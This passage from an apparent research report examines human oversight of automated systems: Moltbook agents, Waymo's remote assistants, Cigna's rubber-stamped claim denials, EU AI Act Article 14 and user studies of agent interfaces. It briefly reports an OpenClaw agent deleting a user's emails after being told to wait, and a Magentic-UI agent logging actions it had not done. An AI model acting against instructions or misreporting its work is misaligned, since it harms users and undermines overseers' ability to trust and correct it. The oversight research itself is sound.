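Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that an outside observer cannot tell whether an agent produced a single post on its own, because a private instruction could have led to the same text at the same time. The exception is a reaction to news that comes too quickly for a person to have written instructions. They accept that groups of accounts can differ in measurable ways. The weak step in Li's account of the viral themes is therefore inferring the origin of one post from the account's usual timing. Li's study is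 reasonable evidence that people were heavily involved in Moltbook, but its percentages are too uncertain to quote as the share of agents that ran by themselves.

### What the agents did on their own

Scott Alexander asked his own agent to take part in Moltbook, and its comments were much like the others on the site. In *Best Of Moltbook*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he argues that comments appeared too quickly for humans to have written them all. Their speed is good evidence that machines generated much of the text, but weaker evidence that the agents acted independently. Li found that four accounts had posted 32% of the comments collected in the first period, almost all on one day and often seconds apart, and attributes them to a single operator.

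The person whose agent founded Crustafarianism says it happened "while I slept". Nobody has confirmed this, but it is quite possible, since an agent on a timer can run while its owner sleeps.

Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*. They followed Moltbook until June and interviewed 11 owners. One owner had given his agent material on theology, sects and slug biology, and was surprised by themes he had "never explicitly told it". Another broadened his agent's subject from food affordability to finance when its replies became repetitive. In a survey of 53 owners, 50 had changed their agent's setup, and about two-thirds made changes at least weekly.

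These owners mostly say they supplied material and adjusted the setup while the agent produced the posts. If they are right, the agents had a good deal of initiative and shared authorship with their owners. But Moltbook doesn't record whether an owner drafted a post, and the survey covered only agents whose posts were unusually distinctive, so less attentive owners may be missing from it.

Agents can also post by themselves without forming a society. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that Moltbook's agents hardly adapted to feedback or to each other, and that none had lasting influence. "Self-organizing" was therefore a poor description even of the posts that no human had prompted.

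### What Waymo's remote assistants control

Waymo's taxis carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, but the company employs remote assistants who respond to the cars' requests for help. Waymo explained this publicly in 2024. Even so, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says the industry's use of such workers was "largely unknown to the public" before the senator's investigation in February 2026. At a Senate hearing that month, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, disclosed that some of the company's remote assistants were overseas.

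Waymo described what they do in a letter dated February 17, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published with other companies' replies.

| Task | Who controls it, according to Waymo |
|---|---|
| Steering, braking and avoiding collisions | The car |
| Deciding when to ask for help | The car |
| Checking whether the cabin is empty or clean | A remote assistant, when the car asks |
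| Finding a way around an obstacle | An assistant can suggest a path, which the car may refuse |
| Getting a stopped car off a fast road | A US specialist can prompt it to creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles (never used outside training) |
| Handling the aftermath of a crash | US specialists deal with the police, riders and towing |

About 70 assistants are on duty at any time, half of them in the Philippines, for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. That is roughly 43 cars per assistant, so they could hardly be driving the whole fleet. Tesla's remote operators have more control, since they can drive a robotaxi at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

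A human assistant can still make an important decision for a car without driving it. The National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after an assistant gave the car incorrect information. Waymo says its cars are designed to reject unsafe path suggestions, but this one relied on the assistant's mistaken answer.

Markey asked seven companies how often their vehicles needed help, and all seven refused to say. Waymo called the figures trade secrets, while maintaining that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an assistant answers. An outside audit in 2025 checked whether the assistants' work counted as assistance or remote driving, and Waymo says its practices followed industry guidance. But people outside the company can't tell how autonomous the cars are without knowing the number of requests and the share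 in which the answer changed what the car did.

### Who gets examined

When people think a machine acted on its own but a person directed it, they ask the wrong questions about what it did. Commentators worried that Eudaemon_0 wanted to hide from humans instead of asking what its owner had told it to promote. *When Agents Talk* makes the same point about security: harmful posts may reflect an operator's configuration rather than the agent's intent. In such a case, removing the agent would do little good because its owner could register another.

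The misattributions are documented, but it has not been shown that they diverted scrutiny from the owners. Nobody has measured how much attention the owners would otherwise have received, and Wiz reported the open database only three days after the site launched.

Waymo's assistants are now widely known to exist, but their working conditions have received little attention. Vendors help supervise the overseas staff. Shifts typically last nine hours, and one runs from 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. Waymo measures performance by correctness and handling time, and after a mistake it suspends an assistant's certification until they have retrained. Pressure to answer quickly could plausibly make errors more likely, though nothing suggests it caused the school bus incident.

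Markey asked about shifts and fatigue, but his report's five main findings concern the frequency of help, overseas staff, driver's licenses, communication delays and unsafe advice. None concerns the assistants' hours, pay or workload. Outsiders also can't estimate the workload without knowing the number of requests. If investigators blame the next error on either the software or one careless worker, they could miss a cause in how the company organizes the work.

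### The opposite mistake

Learning about hidden workers can make people underestimate how much a machine does on its own. After Peña's testimony, many news outlets and social media accounts wrongly reported that remote drivers overseas were controlling Waymo's cars, according to The Verge. They had learned that humans were involved and assumed those humans were driving.

Some critics of Moltbook also overstated how much people controlled its agents. *On Moltbook* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes Cobus Greyling, who works at a company that builds agent systems, as saying that "nothing happens without explicit human direction". In an opinion piece for ArtReview, Santiago Cortes took the number of owners as confirmation that nothing on the site was unprompted. They are right that a person sets up every agent, but that person can either dictate a post word for word or let the agent choose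 what to write about.

These overcorrections are documented, but whether they lead people to dismiss real autonomy in other systems is still debated, because no study appears to have tracked what readers believed or did afterwards. Dismissing it would be risky. In the same month that critics were dismissing Moltbook as puppetry, an agent running on OpenClaw deleted Summer Yue's emails after she had told it to wait. Someone who had concluded from Moltbook that such agents act only when a human directs them would have seen no reason to monitor one.

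## Human sign-off required by law and company procedure

Laws and company procedures often require a person to sign off on what an automated system recommends. Patients, regulators and managers may then assume that the person who signed also made the decision. If the signer never considered the case, people who assume this have underestimated the system's part in the decision. One health insurer's handling of small claims is a well-documented example.

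### Cigna's batch denials

In the fall of 2021, Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. His insurer, Cigna, refused to pay for it in a letter signed by a medical director, one of the doctors it employs to review claims. In March 2023, ProPublica and the Capitol Forum reported that the same director had denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

Cigna used a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Its staff had made a list of tests and procedures and the diagnoses that justified each one. Software compared the codes on incoming bills with the list and flagged mismatches, and medical directors signed the resulting denials in batches. Former employees said the directors saw no patient records. A doctor who had worked there said signing a batch of 50 took ten seconds.

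Company documents showed that doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 denials over two months in 2022, or about 100 hours in total.

Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so a patient who sees a doctor's signature has good reason to think one considered the case. Van Terheyden suspected otherwise because the letter was vague, but he had never heard of PxDx. After a reporter described the process, Maryland's insurance regulator said that directors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would find it difficult to comply with state law. The managers who built PxDx knew how it worked. A former official who helped conceive it said that they thought it might fall into a legal gray zone and that Cigna's lawyers approved it.

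PxDx, which is not an AI agent, applied choices that people had made. In 2014, for example, Cigna added a nerve test to the list after a company presentation estimated that this would lead to more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million. The people who made that choice in effect settled thousands of future claims without seeing any of the patients. If an AI agent judged each claim instead, there might be no such list, and the agent would make more of the decisions itself.

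### Cigna's reply and the lawsuit

Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a longer statement, *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, Cigna said that PxDx covered only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, was applied after patients had received care, and led to automatic payment of 94% of the claims it checked. It also said that medical directors reviewed the mismatches and that the process used no algorithms or AI. In its court answer, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx was an "algorithm", although matching codes against a list is a very simple algorithm in the ordinary sense of the word.

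The 94% figure does not show how carefully doctors reviewed the remaining claims. It would be more useful to know how often a director looked at a mismatch and decided to pay anyway, but Cigna's statement does not give that figure.

Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides summarized their positions. It said directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. If so, they could confirm that the codes didn't match, which takes far less time than judging whether a particular patient needed the test.

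Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Their health plans said that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it met this requirement because doctors used the PxDx algorithm. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California disagreed in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He wrote that Cigna read the plans as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", which conflicted with their plain language. He added that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly could not even provide oversight.

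Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) explains that a ruling at this stage decides only whether the plaintiffs have a plausible claim, so the judge had not found that the doctors behaved this way. He dismissed the plaintiffs' claim for the unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified plan terms that entitled them to payment. He also removed three of the six plaintiffs from the remaining claims because Cigna had provided evidence that it did not use PxDx on their bills.

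One of the others, Randall Rentsch, had received a letter indicating that Cigna had used PxDx on his claims. According to the complaint, he learned only from ProPublica's article that Cigna was using the algorithm. If that is right, naming a system in a letter may not be enough to tell the recipient what the system decided.

In August 2026, the two sides agreed in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) to dismiss another plaintiff, leaving two plaintiffs. A *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) filed later that month shows that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and proposes October 29 as the date for the plaintiffs to ask the court to let the case proceed as a class action. The existing schedule set the trial for November 30, 2027. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut.

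### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

California law and Cigna's plans specify who must make a decision. The European Union's AI Act also sets out what a person overseeing a "high-risk" AI system must be able to do. These systems include many that screen job applicants or assess whether people qualify for credit. The table summarizes the requirements in the European Commission's *Article 14*. A provider develops a system or has it developed, and a deployer is an organization that uses it.

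| Provision | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 14(1) | The provider designs the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use |
| 14(2) | Oversight aims to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse |
| 14(3) | Oversight fits the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider builds the measures in, specifies measures for the deployer to carry out, or does both |
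| 14(4)(a) | Overseers can understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it, and notice when something goes wrong |
| 14(4)(b) | They can remain aware of their possible tendency to rely too much on its output, which the article calls "automation bias" |
| 14(4)(c) | They can interpret the output correctly |
| 14(4)(d) | They can decide not to use the system in a given case, or disregard, override or reverse its output |
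| 14(4)(e) | They can intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar |
| 14(5) | When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, two competent people separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum |

The provision on automation bias is unusual in a law, but it requires little. Providers must enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency, though Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that neither training nor instructions prevent it. The article also requires that overseers be able to override or stop the system. These powers are more concrete, but a reviewer can have them and never use them.

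The Act also requires deployers, under Article 26, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload. A regulator could argue that nobody can "effectively" oversee a system in 1.2 seconds per decision, but would have to rely on general wording.

The Act might not cover a process like PxDx. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, which is roughly how Cigna describes PxDx. Article 14 could therefore give less protection to a person when a fixed list rejects their claim than when a machine-learning model rejects their application, even if nobody read either file.

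### When it applies

Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. The European Union postponed this in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments signed on July 8, 2026. Article 14 will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

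The amendments did not change the wording of Article 14. They also kept the original Act's exemption for systems already in use on the relevant date, which need not comply until their design changes significantly. Because that date is now later, more systems will qualify. A company could therefore keep using an older hiring system without meeting Article 14 until it significantly changes the system's design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed. The amendments also clarified that companies must support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

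Guidance on Article 14 does not appear to have been published yet. In its non-binding *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), the European Commission addresses which systems count as high-risk and promises further guidelines on the requirements. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the drafts make clear that involving a human does not stop a system from being high-risk. Otherwise, a company might have avoided the rules by adding a human sign-off.

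### Whether reviewers change outcomes

In a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) tested human oversight. In their experiment, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from a "generic" AI that discriminated, some from an AI programmed to be fair, and others had no AI.

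The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. People who decided without AI showed less gender bias, though their own prejudices still affected their choices. In later interviews, participants put their companies' interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI's recommendations.

Discrimination can be very hard to detect in individual cases, so the study doesn't show that the professionals were careless or that they thought the AI was fair. Suppose a lender's system approves men who score at least 60 and women who score at least 65. A reviewer who sees it reject a woman with a score of 62 may find the rejection reasonable, since 62 is a middling score. The reviewer would have to see many cases together to learn that the system approves men with the same score.

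A reviewer is more likely to catch an error when a single file contains enough information to expose it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested this with doctors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They randomly assigned 44 physicians in Pakistan to two groups of 22. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. One group's advice had no planted errors, and the other's had deliberate errors in three of the cases.

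Average diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% with the error-free advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors did not lower accuracy in the three cases where the advice was sound, they lowered it by about 28 points in the other three.

These doctors had better conditions than Cigna's medical directors reportedly had. They had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, compared with 1.2 seconds at Cigna, and could read the whole case. They had also completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Such training is one way to meet the provision on automation bias, but it didn't fully protect them from that bias.

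But the doctors did not accept all the flawed advice. If it had reduced their score to zero in three cases and left the others unchanged, their average would have been about 42%, not 73.3%. The trial was small and used written cases, and the doctors could not examine a patient or ask a colleague. Both groups had AI advice, so the trial can't show whether the doctors would have done better without it. It is good evidence that capable reviewers with time to think still miss some errors, but weaker evidence of how many they would miss in a clinic.

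### Whether oversight rules do harm

Ben Green, a scholar of government algorithms, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring human oversight can do harm beyond wasting reviewers' time. He examined 41 policies and found that they depend on people being able to oversee algorithms effectively, which the evidence contradicts. The false reassurance these policies offer can let an agency adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm on the grounds that a human has the final say. When the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the company that sold it can avoid responsibility.

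Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to agencies. Before using an algorithm in a decision, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Cigna is a private company, but its case partly fits the argument. A doctor's signature made a software match look like a clinical judgment, and the rules requiring a doctor did not stop the company from denying claims in bulk. Cigna also defended itself by citing its doctors' involvement.

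But the plaintiffs' surviving claims depend on those same rules. The judge dismissed their direct claim for benefits, leaving claims based on the plans' promise of a medical director and on a California law that allows only a licensed physician or other qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. An oversight rule can therefore create accountability if a court asks whether the human really decided, though in this case the question reached a court only after journalists had obtained internal documents.

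The strongest reply to Green is that many of the failures come from poor working conditions, and that a reviewer with enough time, the authority to disagree and independent information can catch errors. Van Terheyden's appeal partly supports this. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no previous vitamin D deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he had one. An outside doctor then read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. Both reviewers apparently had records to read, so the outside doctor's independence may have mattered more than the extra information. This is only one case, and the two doctors might have disagreed for other reasons.

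Reversals on appeal may also indicate that denials were wrong. ProPublica reported that Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers wrote to Cigna about a different group of denials, in which the company refused to approve procedures in advance, and that about 80% of those were reversed. She argued that if PxDx denials were similar, patients were paying for care that their insurance should have covered. But people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, and an appeal can introduce information that the first reviewer didn't have.

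Giving reviewers enough time is expensive. If doctors had spent five minutes on each of Cigna's 300,000 denials, they would have needed 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full-time for the two months. Former executives told ProPublica that processing an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests, so Cigna had previously paid many small claims without reviewing them. Requiring genuine review might therefore help patients mainly by making small claims cheaper for insurers to pay than to deny.

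Green and his critics may disagree less than they seem to. He would allow human oversight where there is evidence that it works, and the reply describes conditions under which it might work. The doctors' trial partly supports both positions because the physicians, who had time and information, avoided much of the possible damage but still lost accuracy. Green's approach is the safer default because an organization that must demonstrate effective review before using a system can't rely on a signature alone.

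### How to tell review from rubber-stamping

Such a demonstration would need measurements, and time per case is the easiest to collect because most software already records it. It is most useful for ruling out review, since nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. A long time proves little because the reviewer may have left the file open while away. Averages can also mislead. If a director spends two minutes on one claim in a hundred and approves the rest in a single click, her average is 1.2 seconds per claim, even though she reviewed one of them.

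Override rates are more informative when compared with the system's known error rate. Suppose 10% of a system's denials are wrong and reviewers overturn 1% of all denials. Even if every reversal is correct, reviewers catch only one wrong denial in ten. As with approval rates for permission prompts, the override rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers are careful.

Appeals alone can't establish the error rate, because too few people file them. In one document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Suppose that 5% of the 300,000 did so and won 80% of the time, the same rate as for the other denials. Cigna would then know of 12,000 wrong denials, or 4% of the total. The true share could be anywhere from 4% to 99%, depending on how many of the 285,000 unchallenged denials were wrong. To narrow this range, independent doctors would have to review a random sample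 of denials with the full medical records. The insurer would also have to decide what counts as an error, since a denial can follow the coverage policy and still be wrong for the patient.

Seeded test cases directly measure whether reviewers catch mistakes. An organization inserts unmarked cases in which it knows the recommendation is wrong and counts how many the reviewers reject. Airport security similarly projects images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real bags. Anthropic's trial of permission prompts used the same method.

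A few cases with planted errors are enough to expose a reviewer who approves everything. A reviewer who normally catches 80% of such errors would miss all five in a five-case test only about once in 3,000 tests. Distinguishing a reviewer who catches 80% from one who catches 60% takes many more cases. The organization also has to intercept the planted cases before they affect anyone, for example by holding back the denial letters. The planted errors need to resemble the system's real mistakes, because reviewers can pass a test made of obvious errors and still miss the ones that matter.

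Tests of whether reviewers catch discrimination should use paired cases. An employer could take two applications that differ only in the applicant's gender, recommend hiring the man and rejecting the woman, and have the applications reviewed on different days or by different people. If the reviewers usually accept both recommendations, their oversight isn't preventing the discrimination, even though each decision looks reasonable on its own.

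Reviewers who know about the tests will probably be more careful. This makes the results less typical of unmonitored work, but it could improve the reviewers' work if the tests continue. Seeding works less well for choices with several defensible answers, like those in the farm trial, because there is no wrong recommendation to insert. For such choices, an organization could instead assign the system's preference at random, as that trial did.

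## Interfaces and labels meant to correct users' beliefs

An organization can test whether its reviewers catch mistakes, but most people who use an agent have nobody to test them. They depend on what the interface shows them, such as a plan, a record of the agent's actions or a live view of its screen. Better designs could make users' beliefs about the agent more accurate, lead them to check more, or help them catch more errors, but a design that does one of these may not do the others. For example, a user may learn from a label that an agent never asks before acting and still leave it unwatched. Another may read the whole record and miss the mistake in it.

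### What first-time users expect

In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) observed 31 people who had never used an agent before. Each participant used OpenAI's Operator or a similar agent, Manus, for two 20-minute tasks, such as planning a holiday or making slides for a talk. They mostly finished the tasks and rated the agents' usability as good to excellent, but they often misjudged what the agents would do.

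Some participants thought they had to hand over a task one step at a time. They typed only the first step, and the agent treated it as the whole job. One expected to supply the source material for the slides and was surprised when the agent did the research. Others assumed Operator could make slides itself, but it relied on outside software and kept asking them to take over the browser and sign in. One participant thought these requests were for help making the slides and complained, "you're throwing the job back at me".

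Participants couldn't predict what a request would set off, so many hesitated before sending one, which Shome and colleagues call "prompt gambling". They learned by trial and error, but most of what they learned applied only to the task at hand.

Trial and error also works badly when failures are hard to see. Fourteen of the 31 users ran into at least one operational error. When Operator froze, it usually gave no error message, and many users didn't realize anything had gone wrong. Those who noticed it wasn't making progress blamed the website, their own computer or themselves. The study is good evidence of what novices believe, but it didn't measure how often they checked the agents' work or how many mistakes they caught.

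In *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues at Apple (2026) studied what people want an agent to tell them. They reviewed nine existing agents, then had 20 people use a web agent simulated by a researcher. It sometimes worked normally, sometimes made errors and sometimes did something risky.

MacDailyNews' *Apple studies what real users expect from AI agents* (2026) reports that people unfamiliar with an interface wanted more explanations and more pauses for confirmation, even when little was at stake. They quickly lost trust in an agent that silently made assumptions. heise online's *Apple Study* reports that people preferred an agent they could understand to a more powerful one they couldn't.

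These are preferences, and people may not use the information they ask for. Several of Shome's participants ignored pages of logs, and one described the output as "non-stop spewing". Users of Claude Code approve nearly all the confirmation requests they get. In Apple's study, a researcher played the agent, so the study can show how people react to an error but not what they would believe after weeks with a real agent.

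### Plans shown in advance

An agent that shows its plan gives the user a chance to object before it acts. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, already an old model by then. Each person did six simulated everyday tasks. Some could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action as the agent carried it out, some could do both, and the rest neither.

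Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right result. He and colleagues counted trust as well calibrated if a participant trusted a high-quality plan or distrusted a flawed one. The table compares participants who could not change anything with those who could change both the plan and the actions.

| Task | Original plan | Well-calibrated trust in the plan, no control | Correct result, no control | Correct result, control of both stages |
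|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | flawed | 11% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card | flawed | 21% | 78% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | flawed | 10% | 44% | 52% |
| Set alarms | good | 94% | 95% | 82% |
| Book flights | good | 87% | 98% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | good | 81% | 6% | 22% |

People were good at trusting good plans but very bad at distrusting flawed ones. On average, all four groups judged the plans correctly 50% or 51% of the time, about the same as someone who trusted all six original plans. Being able to edit the plan therefore didn't improve people's judgment of it, and control over the actions didn't improve their judgment of the final result.

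He et al. think the plans misled people because they looked convincing. They were orderly and numbered, and they covered most of what the user had asked for. The currency plan, for example, put two transactions in one step. The software turned each step into a single action, so it left one transaction out. A tutorial had explained the format, but the plan looked complete to anyone reading it as ordinary English. To spot the flaw, users needed to know what the agent would do with the plan.

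A good plan didn't guarantee a good result either. In the Japan task, the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, although the plan was sound. For people who couldn't edit the plan, control over the agent's actions raised the success rate from 6% to 23%. Across all the tasks, 235 of the 717 runs with a top-rated plan ended in a wrong result.

People who edited the alarm plan tended to make it worse, and fewer of them got the right result. User involvement also took more mental effort and made people less confident, without making their trust more accurate. The four groups' average success rates across the six tasks did not differ significantly.

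Showing plans thus failed to correct users' beliefs and helped them fix errors only in some tasks. We can't tell from the experiment whether seeing a plan makes people check more in ordinary use, because participants were asked to review the plans. Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. Claude Code users also engage with plans, rejecting 39% of them. Current models plan much better than GPT-3.5-turbo, so the experiment's success rates are out of date, but users who see fewer flawed plans also have less reason to look for flaws.

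### Records of what the agent did

Many agents also keep a record of their steps that users can read afterwards. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of such records, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays a log of its actions with summaries and screenshots.

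In the first study, participants used the agent as it was. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those participants noticed, and they still didn't reach the right answer. In another task, a participant believed an incorrect log entry that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart, when it had added only two.

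The second study compared three ways of summarizing a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's steps. A "citation" summary described the work in a short text linked to screenshots. A "specification" listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed.

| Summary | Wrong answers caught | All answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 6.5 minutes |
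| Citation | 52% | 63% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 8.7 minutes |

Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But participants' explanations suggest why the flowchart did badly. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the process looked reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did". An agent can still carry out a step wrongly even when the sequence of steps is sensible.

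For the third study, the researchers added the specification to the full log and linked each item to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the original log. Half the answers were wrong. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new interface and 35 of 48 with the original log.

Even that small improvement came from rejecting fewer correct answers, not from catching more errors. The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface but rejected two more correct answers when using the old log.

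Participants did seem to catch errors faster with the new interface, taking an average of 230 seconds compared with 271 with the old log, although with so few people the difference could be due to chance. The new interface also raised their average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The programmers who missed hidden defects had been similarly confident.

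In this study, a clearer record left users more confident in false conclusions, and they caught no more errors. The checklist itself may have contributed, because the researchers based it on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the user saw a green check mark beside that requirement. The study didn't measure how much people would check in everyday use. Many participants repeated the task themselves in a browser, which several said they wouldn't normally do.

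The list of assumptions may be more useful for correcting beliefs about authorship, because it shows users choices they might not know the agent had made. In the aquarium task, for instance, the agent assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price. Only two of the 12 participants in the first study noticed. In the third study, three participants disagreed with some of the listed assumptions and would have changed them. But the study scored only whether people judged the answers correctly, not whether the list gave them a better idea of how much the agent had decided.

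### Watching the agent live

A user who watches an agent work can stop it before it makes a mistake. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested live supervision on 16 websites that each contained one "dark pattern", a design that manipulates visitors into a choice. The 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised the agent Operator on the other eight. For the supervised tasks, they watched recordings that showed the agent's written plan beside its screen. They could pause the recording or skip the task if they disagreed, and letting the recording continue counted as approval.

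Participants avoided ten of the manipulations more often when supervising an agent than when working alone. They avoided two less often, and supervising made no difference for four. These results favor supervising an agent over working alone, but they don't show what a supervisor adds to the agent.

In an earlier phase, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations by itself and stopped to ask the user about the other five. For those 11, supervised runs avoided the manipulation at least 91% of the time, as one would expect if participants simply let Operator continue. Participants' own judgment probably mattered most for the five that Operator asked about.

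| Manipulation | Avoided working alone | Avoided supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful option selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Important information disguised | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only seemed compulsory | 40% | 25% |

On average, people avoided these five manipulations 54% of the time when supervising and 33% when working alone. The percentages in individual rows are uncertain because each is based on only about a dozen people. Still, participants supervising an agent that had stopped to ask in the earlier phase let almost half of these manipulations through.

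Supervising also made participants slightly less likely to notice that a site was manipulating them. They reported noticing nothing in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when working alone. Several had looked only at whatever the agent was using. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones". Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent did something, and one of them assumed it had picked a product because it was the cheapest.

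Better avoidance can accompany lower awareness because participants often stopped a task for another reason, such as the agent not scrolling through the terms and conditions. Stopping for such a reason is sensible, but it protects the user only if the agent does something that looks odd.

The study didn't test whether a live view makes people check more, because participants had agreed to watch and had no other work to do. Someone who uses an agent to save time will probably watch much less.

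### Agents that change how often they ask

An agent could ask more in some situations than in others, since always asking is tiresome and never asking is risky. Salikutluk and colleagues tested this in *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace Setting* (2024). People worked on a task in a simulated workspace with an agent whose autonomy either stayed fixed or changed with the situation. Teams performed best with the agent that adapted, and participants rated it the most intelligent.

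Teamwork can improve without users knowing how independently the agent is working at any given moment, or catching more of its mistakes. An agent that adapts when it asks for approval could also make false beliefs more likely. A user who has seen it ask before several purchases may expect it to ask before the next, but the agent may treat that one as routine.

Participants in the study by Tang and colleagues wanted the agent to ask at different moments. Operator chose among several suitable products by itself, then asked for approval before placing the order. One participant would have preferred to see the top three products and decide.

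Tang and colleagues propose that either the agent or the user should be able to start a handover. The agent would ask the user when instructions were ambiguous or a page looked manipulative, and the user could take control at any time. The researchers haven't tested this proposal, and it depends on the agent recognizing when to ask. None of the six agents in the first phase of their study explicitly recognized more than six of the 16 manipulations.

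### Autonomy certificates

A label could show people how independently an agent can work before they start using it. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng and colleagues propose certificates that would state the highest of five autonomy levels at which an agent can operate. Each certificate would apply to a specific combination of model, prompts, tools and environment.

An outside body would issue the certificates. It could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as the evaluator METR, or a company. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent never exceeds a certain level of autonomy. The issuer would then run its own tests before granting the certificate or asking for changes.

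Feng and colleagues suggest a way to measure an agent's autonomy level. The agent first attempts a set of tasks without a user. If it reaches the pass mark, it is at L5. If not, a user gives it approvals, then advice, and then more help until it passes. Because the level depends on how much help the agent needed, it comes closer to measuring self-sufficiency than initiative. An agent that emails customers without asking, but can't finish the job without advice, might receive a fairly low level, and the emails could then surprise its users.

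The certificate would expire if the developer changed the agent's tools or environment, for example by giving it access to a database. But users can change an agent's autonomy too. In Claude Code, they can switch from approving most actions to approving almost none without installing anything. If a certificate covered the most permissive setting, users would learn little from it about a session in which the agent asks before most actions. If each setting had its own certificate, users would have to know which setting was on, and they may be wrong about that.

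An agent's behavior can also change when its settings don't, as Summer Yue found when she moved hers to a larger inbox. A developer seems very unlikely to renew a certificate because a user has more email.

Nobody appears to have tested whether certificates would affect what users believe, how much they check or how many errors they catch. Feng and colleagues wrote the proposal mainly for developers, who could use certificates to assess risks or to choose agents that work well together. A label may influence ordinary users mostly at first, as the names of driver-assistance systems seem to. An indicator of the current setting would probably help them more, as long as it was accurate and they understood it.

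### Whether agents wear down their overseers

Better information helps only if the user can still judge it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents erode this ability, much as Bainbridge argued that automation erodes its operators' skills. People who hand work to an agent get less practice at the task, and also at looking for evidence and weighing alternatives.

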